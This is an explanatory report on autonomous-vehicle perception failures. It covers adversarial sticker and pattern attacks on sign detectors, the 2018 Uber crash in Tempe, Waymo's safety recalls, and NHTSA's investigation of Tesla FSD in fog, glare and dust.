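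When the team applied the metric to earlier hiding attacks on research detectors, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7% for attackers who know the detector's internals. It was about 13% for stickers carried over from one detector to another. A refinement to the sticker design that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points could add as little as one.

These calculations are for research detectors with a memory added, and they don't show how much of the cars' resistance came from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest only that it might be a major factor. The commercial detectors may also differ enough from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN that many of the stickers never worked on them at any distance. Separating the two causes would require the cars' frame-by-frame detections, or a way to switch the memory off.

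The metric also suggests that testing at 5 mph may have made the cars seem more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be on a road. In Nassi's experiment, the Tesla registered a projected stop sign every time it was shown for at least 416 milliseconds. If t is set to that duration as a rough illustration, a 50-metre approach has about 11 segments at 25 mph and about 54 at 5 mph. If the segments are independent, stickers that work in 90% of them would hide the sign throughout 31% of the faster approaches and 0.3% of the slower ones. The true difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring segments at low speed look very alike.

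Engineers could make false signs harder to create by requiring several detections before the car stores a sign in memory. Suppose an appearing attack works at 20% of moments. Over ten independent moments, it succeeds 89% of the time if the car needs one detection and 32% if it needs three. But requiring three detections also helps hiding attacks. Stickers that hide the real sign at 80% of moments would succeed 68% of the time instead of 11%. Requiring more detections therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives, much as raising the threshold does.

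### False signs in front of production cars

Wang's team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so its conclusion that false signs are easier to produce was based on the analysis. In a press release from UC Irvine (2025), Wang nevertheless said that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The release presents the study as showing that stickers can confuse "self-driving vehicles", and mentions Waymo's rides and Tesla's Autopilot as reasons for concern. It omits that the stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations, and the tested cars were consumer models rather than driverless taxis.

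*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) provides more direct evidence. The team tested patterns that look like street art or advertising but that detectors identify as road signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the patterns, ten times in each scenario, with the pattern either ahead of the car or off to one side. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away from the site until its memory of the sign had cleared, as Wang's study recommends.

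The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs, far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the analysis of memory predicts. The comparison isn't controlled, though, and differences in the cars, the signs and the method of designing the patterns may all have contributed to the gap. The two studies also share two authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

In the tests on cars, the false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a warning about children crossing. One of the two cars doesn't read stop signs. To test stop signs, Ma and colleagues filmed the pattern outdoors and ran a research detector on the video. At night the detector reported a stop sign in only 47.8% of frames, but they expect the pattern to mislead a car with memory every time, for the reason in the table above.

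However, a single false detection may not be enough to make a car brake. Ma's team also used a driving simulator, in which their own pattern made the car stop in all ten runs and three patterns from earlier work never did. They attribute this mainly to distance, because detectors reported the earlier patterns only when the car was already close, too late to affect its decisions. The formula for appearing attacks gives the chance that a false sign enters the car's memory, so the chance of an unnecessary stop can be lower.

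Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the images. When shown their patterns, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign of the relevant type, compared with 90% for genuine signs, so most people would not share the car's error. Only 41% thought the patterns were likely to appear in daily life, so a driver might well notice something odd at the roadside without realising that it could affect the car.

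The stop signs on Carr's shirt and Weedman's billboard were false signs of this easier kind. A needless stop is usually less harmful than a missed stop sign, but Ma and colleagues point out that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car slow suddenly and be hit from behind.

### Tests that stop at the model

Many newer papers still test models outside a car. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports results only for LISA-CNN, the type of network that Eykholt's team had attacked eight years earlier. The paper justifies this choice by calling LISA-CNN the most common model for sign recognition, and suggests that the ideas should apply equally to other models. Wang's results give good reason to doubt that they do, at least for commercial cars.

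*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026) describes an experiment with Eykholt's method on a real 35 mph sign. Two printed bars covered about 19% of the sign. Four ordinary research classifiers each labelled photographs taken from four distances and were right in six of the 16 cases. When trained with the paper's proposed defence, they were right in 12. The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is small and the farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres away. A car at 25 mph covers that distance in about 0.4 seconds and would normally have had many earlier chances to detect the sign.

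*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an infrared display against research classifiers, using the team's own camera in a car travelling at no more than 10 km/h. The test included real motion, but the classifiers' output did not pass through a manufacturer's tracking, memory or driving software. This matters because, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), an earlier study by Wang and others found that attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets could still have no effect on a complete driving system.

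Tests on models are useful for comparing attacks and defences, and they are much cheaper than tests on several cars. They can also reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. But their success rates can overestimate or underestimate how often an attack would work on a car. If the car stores signs it has already detected, the rates tend to be too high for attacks that hide a sign and too low for attacks that make a false one appear. A few cars may also have weaknesses that a research detector doesn't share.

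Outsiders are unlikely to find out which cars those are. Wang and colleagues informed the companies about their results but kept the cars anonymous. They published a list of five models, of which they had tested four, so that readers could not identify the vulnerable one by elimination. In their slides, they mention no reply from a manufacturer. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), who describe a different attack using infrared light in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, sent their findings to companies including Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla. Anonymity makes the successful attack harder to copy, but it also prevents owners from learning whether the stop-sign function failed in their model, and other researchers from checking whether the maker has fixed it.

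## Driverless cars in unfamiliar road scenes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

The sticker tests on commercial cars recorded only what appeared on the dashboard. The evidence from Tempe is much fuller because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's internal data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go, from first detection to impact. This detail makes it possible to ask whether the software made an error of perception, prediction or decision.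 In a perception error, the software misses an object or mistakes it for something else. In a prediction error, it detects the object but is wrong about where the object will go. In a decision error, it has a good enough account of the scene but still chooses a bad action. An early error often causes a later one, so a single crash can involve all three.

### Five seconds in Tempe

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data to detect objects and classify them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for that class in that place, such as travelling along a lane, and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it.

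Two rules in this design mattered a great deal. The software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
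| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round the object |
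| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car did slow from 45 to 39 mph before it hit Herzberg, but apparently because its route had a right turn ahead.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, which was a vision failure. But "bicycle" was a reasonable description of a person with a bicycle, and it would have been good enough if the software had also detected that the bicycle was crossing the lane. Instead, it predicted that a bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane.

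Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. Without them, it could hardly have predicted her path better, because a single position gives no speed or direction. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered nearly 8 metres, about the width of two lanes, between the first detection and the impact. A much simpler program that joined up her positions, however it classified her, would have shown her heading for the car's lane.

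The NTSB also blames the system's design for making no allowance for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. According to another part of the report, the software had no set goal for such people but could still predict that they would cross if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. This did not help Herzberg because the software never classified her correctly.

Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but a person walking a bicycle across traffic at night, far from a crossing, was unusual. The cameras were not the main failure. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, although investigators who returned at the same time of night could see much better than the footage suggests. Radar and lidar detected her earlier, but the software failed to use most of the extra warning time.

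### Braking that came too late

By the time the software had the right path, its braking rules made things worse. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and also limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required harder or faster-building braking, the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. After that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

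By a rough calculation from these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from about 45 mph. It had just under 50 metres left 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then would have let it stop in time without exceeding its own limits. At 1.2 seconds it had about 22 metres left and could no longer stop within them. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph if the force had built up at the permitted rate, or about 18 mph if the full 7 metres per second squared had been available immediately. The second of suppressed braking may therefore have affected how hard the car hit her, but the earlier failure to predict was the reason it could no longer stop in time.

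Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that weren't there. This is a reasonable worry, and Weedman's Tesla did something similar when it stopped for a billboard. But the delay made Uber rely on the operator in situations the software could no longer handle, and the software gave her no warning when the delay began, alerting her only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

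The safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. Her last long glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, covering almost the whole period in which the car was tracking Herzberg. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

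The car also had Volvo's automatic braking system, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have been slower.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings do not rule out a serious fault in the software, because everyone involved expected an experimental system to make mistakes and the operator was there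 to catch them.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard to lessen an impact it couldn't prevent. Fortune reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may well be true, but Uber's engineers knew the details of this crash when they revised the software, so it is a weak test of how the new version would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

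### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Much of the public evidence about mistakes by Waymo's driverless taxis comes from recall filings, which Waymo writes and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes. These recalls usually involve a software update or a restriction on where the cars may go. The number of vehicles recalled includes every vehicle that had the software, which can be far more than the number that made a mistake. The filings are much less detailed than the Tempe report, and they give the company's own view of the cause.

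In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo had driven around such a bus. The car first stopped, then turned right to get around the front of the bus, turned left across it, and drove away down its other side. It passed the extended crossing arm, close to children who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

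A car that stops for a bus has evidently detected something, but it might have stopped for any large vehicle in the way without recognising a school bus with its signals on. Stopping still makes a simple failure to detect the bus less likely, and Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) places the fault at a stage after detection.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. This version sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off to clear the path. Earlier software had the same rule about priority vehicles, apparently without this problem. The new prediction method caused the rule to override the requirement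 to wait.

Waymo's repair mainly changed how the car decides what to do. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Changing the decision is sensible, since a car should wait for the children even if it correctly judges that it is blocking the bus. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

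The school authorities' counts are higher. The district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These totals needn't conflict with Waymo's, because a bus camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation, and some of the 19 may have had other causes. In one Austin case, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology. The district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

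*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reports Waymo's belief that the updates it had made by 17 November "meaningfully improved performance". On 6 November 2026, however, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

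Both statements can be true, and neither gives the rate at which the cars now pass school buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents isn't public and that the query is not a finding. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished the repair, and the query came nearly a year later. If the cars had kept passing buses at a constant rate, about 85% of the cases would have come after the repair (somewhat fewer, allowing for the summer holidays). "A majority" could therefore mean that the repair cut the rate a good deal or that it did nothing, but either way cars with the new software still passed school buses. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and issues one.

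The later incidents may also have different causes, which NHTSA says it wants to identify. The NTSB is separately investigating cases in Austin, including two from 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the repair. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregator's summary and not a strong source, describes a January case in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and drove on only after a remote worker mistakenly told it that it could proceed. If that account is right, the remote worker made the error in that case, not the car's software.

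In another January case, a Waymo travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone hit a nine-year-old girl who had climbed out of a car in a line of stopped traffic, according to Head Topics. She had minor injuries. The Waymo might have hit her even if it had detected her the instant she appeared. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, when a careful driver would expect children to step out from between cars even when none are visible.

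### Water that the car had detected

Waymo's flooding recall initially appears to be the clearest case of a car making the wrong decision about a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because they might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

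The surface of a flood hides the road beneath it, so a car can correctly detect water ahead without being able to tell whether it is five centimetres deep or fifty. Slowing down would be a reasonable response to a large puddle, but a car that only slows down for a flood still drives into it. The car had apparently detected the hazard but had no good policy for one whose severity it couldn't determine.

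Waymo's interim remedy did not change that policy. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood, and said it was still developing a final remedy. Keeping cars out of unfamiliar conditions can be safer than relying on them to cope, but it requires predicting where those conditions will occur. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

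Driverless cars that stop when they meet an unfamiliar scene can cause disruption, especially when many stop at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. Head Topics reports that the taxis blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them. A single stationary car is usually a nuisance, but a power cut puts the same unfamiliar scene in front of many cars that run much the same software.

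### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo admits a failure to see most plainly in its recall over freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, reports that in Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" and entered planned roadworks. It also reports that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where work was under way.

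Waymo said its Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. The first fault is a bad decision, in which the car recognises that the lane is closed but enters it anyway to avoid something it rates as worse, while in the second the car doesn't recognise the closure. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars had each fault. The remedy addressed both by improving recognition of roadworks and giving a higher priority to avoiding them. It also made cars slow down when they might already be in a work zone.

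A car can detect cones and still fail to recognise roadworks. The Denver man's trap worked only because Waymo's cars detect cones. On a freeway, the car also has to work out what a row of cones means, including which side is closed and whether a gap is an entrance or just the space between two cones. Each object may be familiar while the layout is new, which is also why a stop sign on a shirt is difficult. The filing doesn't give enough detail to confirm that this is what went wrong in California, but it would explain how a car could drive between cones it had detected.

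Passengers could find the car's behaviour inexplicable. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that drove through roadworks in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up".

Thirteen cars are a small part of a fleet of nearly 3,900, and Waymo says its taxis have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Five cars made the same error in Phoenix on one day, though, and seven did in the Bay Area on another. A human driver may well read a closure correctly after another has misread it, but cars with the same software are likely to repeat the error until somebody restricts them or reopens the road.

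Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June, but its cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight of them failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three days later three more entered roadworks marked with cones. The company reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

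California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101, and one that had tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of that car to slow it down. A moving police car holding back a whole freeway is a less familiar sight than a row of cones, but the published accounts don't establish whether the Waymo misread it or took it for an ordinary slow car to overtake.

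Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere and filed a new recall on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The repeat events are better evidence of a lasting weakness than the first 13 were, because Waymo had known about the problem since April and had released software to improve the recognition of roadworks. The new cases may involve closures unlike the ones its engineers had prepared for, or the June update may not have worked well enough. Waymo does not mention glare, fog or dirty lenses in its account of either the spring or the autumn cases, although these are at the centre of a federal investigation into Tesla's cameras.

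### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises from the filing. A Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to, and crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

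The car detected the officer, recognised the signal and followed it, but dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo's own analysis found this, and that the company knows of no other collision with the same cause. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

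Uber's software made a related error in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Both cars obtained the information they needed and then stopped using it. A better detector would have helped Uber's car by classifying Herzberg consistently, but it could not have detected the officer near the Waymo while he was behind other vehicles.

Wang's team found that some production cars keep a stop sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappears. An officer's instruction is harder to store, because a car can discard a stop sign once it has driven past, but an order to wait applies until the officer gives another signal or stops directing traffic. A car that discards the order too early may drive into the junction, as this one did, and a car that keeps it too long could stay stopped after the officer has left.

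## Driving cameras in glare, fog and dust

Fog, dust or low sun can spoil most of a camera's picture at once, whereas a lorry that hides a police officer leaves the rest of the picture intact. A detector that finds nothing in a spoiled picture gives the same output as one pointed at an empty road.

### What fog and glare do to the pixels

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. A standard formula describes the result:

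brightness in the image = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t)

Here t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It equals e^(−βd), where d is the distance in metres and β measures how dense the fog is. β is about 0.03 in fog where a person can just make out large dark objects at 100 metres. Suppose that, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the fog is 200, a dark car is 40 and the paler road it is on is 120.

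| Distance | Light that gets through | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without fog | 100% | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 20 m | 55% | 112 | 156 | 44 |
| 50 m | 22% | 164 | 182 | 18 |
| 100 m | 5% | 192 | 196 | 4 |

The edge filters in a network's first layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so in fog their response to a car weakens as it gets farther away. A difference of 4 in pixel value may be no larger than the camera's random noise. Airborne dust has much the same effect, but it often comes in clouds, so the view can deteriorate within a second or two.

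Glare from a low sun can push the pixels around it to their maximum value of 255. If a white van and the sky behind it both reach 255, the outline between them disappears, and no later processing of that image can recover it. Fog, by contrast, leaves a small difference that software can sometimes amplify. A shorter exposure keeps the bright area below the limit but darkens everything else, so a pedestrian in the shade may become indistinguishable from image noise.

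### Why the detector reports nothing

A human driver in thick fog knows that she can't see, but an ordinary object detector has no output to indicate this. Fog weakens the edges in an image, which generally lowers the detector's confidence scores. If a lorry scores 0.9 on a clear day and 0.3 in fog, a threshold of 0.5 removes it, and the planning software receives the same empty list as it would for an empty road. The "background" label doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it covers both bare tarmac and areas where fog hides whatever is there.

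Training on more foggy images can help while some trace of the lorry remains visible. Once the fog hides it completely, there is nothing to learn from, so the car needs a separate check on whether the picture is usable. That check could look for lane markings that fade out too soon, or for large patches of pixels stuck at 255. Its threshold has to be sensitive enough to detect fog, but not so sensitive that it sounds an alarm every sunny evening and drivers stop paying attention.

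The system also has to respond to the fog before any hazard appears. A car at 65 mph needs about 60 metres to stop under firm braking, and it travels another 44 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, an alert given when a stationary lorry comes into view is slightly too late.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route, including on city streets, while the driver remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in the worst crash, and the other three involved Model 3s.

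NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency's first letter to Tesla in the case, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". Rain and darkness can fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights may deal with them. The agency's main examples of reduced visibility are glare, fog and airborne dust, which it calls relatively common.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in 2024, and nine crashes, with one death and one injury (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto reported that the agency was also examining whether six more crashes were related.

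NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the two-page document that closed the first stage, gives the fullest public account of the evidence. It describes a "degradation detection system" that Tesla developed when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The system is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

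Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the degradation or warned the driver too late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The missed or late warnings may have had the same cause as the missed vehicles, since fog that hides a lorry's outline can also hide whatever the degradation detector relies on. Losing a vehicle and never detecting it need somewhat different fixes. The software could keep treating a lorry it has already tracked as present for a few seconds after it fades from view. If the car never detected the lorry, the only protection is to slow down or hand over control because the view is poor.

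Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 under NHTSA's crash-reporting order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA says that, according to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the three would not have occurred. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, for example by giving the driver time to brake and hit something more slowly. Tesla's analysis also implies that the update would not have affected the other six.

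Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a second change, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the degradation that glare causes. Judging by its name, the software works from the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished 8-bit picture. Raw readings usually have finer brightness steps and cover a wider range of bright light, so using them could preserve some outlines that an ordinary image loses. It couldn't recover detail where the light exceeded the sensor's limit, and it would help less in fog, which scatters light before it enters the lens. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the change or which cars had it.

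### What the regulator asked for in July

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, makes 24 requests of Tesla, several of them about the thresholds described above. For two versions of the visibility check, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency asks for the thresholds, the number of training images with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of right and wrong results. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. The request doesn't show that Tesla made this trade-off, but the question is sensible because Uber, worried about false alarms, had delayed braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

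An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what evidence Tesla had about the effect on drivers. A driver watching the road is more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a red one with a sound. The fatal crash happened the year before, so the change can't explain it, and NHTSA has not said whether the change contributed to any of the other crashes.

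The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes either claim has less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

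The request that attracted the most press attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. Electrek (2026) treats the title as telling but acknowledges that the contents aren't public. The title is weak evidence, since the document could be a general argument for radar, an account of one incident or a joke.

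Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including the ones on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, false braking and the data from each crash. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The public may learn little from the answers, because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its response to the first letter confidential. Tesla argued that release would cause substantial competitive harm, partly because the response explained what FSD can do in reduced visibility.

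In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as ongoing. The article is mainly about a Tesla that drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash can't yet count as a tenth case.

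### Nine crashes without a mileage

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because that requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes would be roughly one per million miles if FSD drove 10 million miles in those conditions, but roughly one per 110 million if it drove a billion. The 3.2 million vehicles can't be used to estimate that mileage, because the total includes cars whose owners hardly use FSD. Comparing FSD with human drivers would also require data on human crashes and mileage in the same conditions.

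In its July letter, NHTSA asks for total monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility. Even a complete answer would omit the most important denominator, the miles driven in poor visibility, which is needed to calculate the failure rate in those conditions.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla may also receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy a car's communication equipment, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, so the missing cases could include some of the worst.

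The late alerts found in the nine cases also don't show how often the system works. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to review. A system that warned drivers in time on 99% of foggy drives could therefore still have late or missing alerts in most of its reported crashes. The counts of right and wrong results that NHTSA has requested would be a better measure, provided that Tesla's test images resemble real fog and glare.

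The crashes show that FSD has more than once kept driving in ordinary bad conditions without giving a useful warning. A regulator looking for a defect doesn't need to prove that FSD is worse than a human driver overall. A good average record in clear weather would not excuse a warning system that fails in the conditions it was built for.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

The Associated Press notes that other autonomous vehicles use sensors such as lidar alongside cameras, which Musk has dismissed as unnecessary. He has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In an exchange with an Electrek writer, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise".

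Adding a second sensor can make a car's distance estimates worse, depending on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose that, in clear weather, a camera system measures the distance to a lorry with a typical error of 2 metres and a crude radar with a typical error of 6. If the errors are independent, a simple average of the two has a typical error of 3.2 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. Weighting each sensor by its reliability, in this case 90% for the camera and 10% for the radar, reduces the error to 1.9 metres. With the right weights, a second sensor with independent errors doesn't make the estimate worse.

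The right weights change with the weather. If fog raises the camera's error to 20 metres and the car keeps the 90/10 split, the combined error is 18 metres, so the radar hardly helps. If the car detects the fog and changes the weights, the error falls to 5.7 metres. A car with radar therefore still needs to detect when its cameras are degraded, but it can then rely more on the radar. A car with only cameras can do little except slow down and alert the driver.

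Conflicting camera and radar readings about whether an object exists are harder to reconcile, because averaging them doesn't help. Radar can pick up strong echoes from a metal bridge or a drain cover, so a car that brakes for every echo will often brake for nothing. If it brakes only when the camera also detects an object, radar won't make it brake for obstacles the camera misses in fog. The Tesla in Nassi's experiments braked for a projected image of a pedestrian even though it had radar.

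Electrek argues that Musk's objection applies to old, coarse radar. Its writer told Musk about high-definition radars that already existed, and says Musk didn't respond to that point. Electrek also reports that Musk conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no good enough radar existed. This suggests the two sides disagreed more about the available hardware than about the principle, and imaging radar is now widely available. Electrek is a committed critic here, though, and even with better hardware, Tesla would still have to combine the sensors well.

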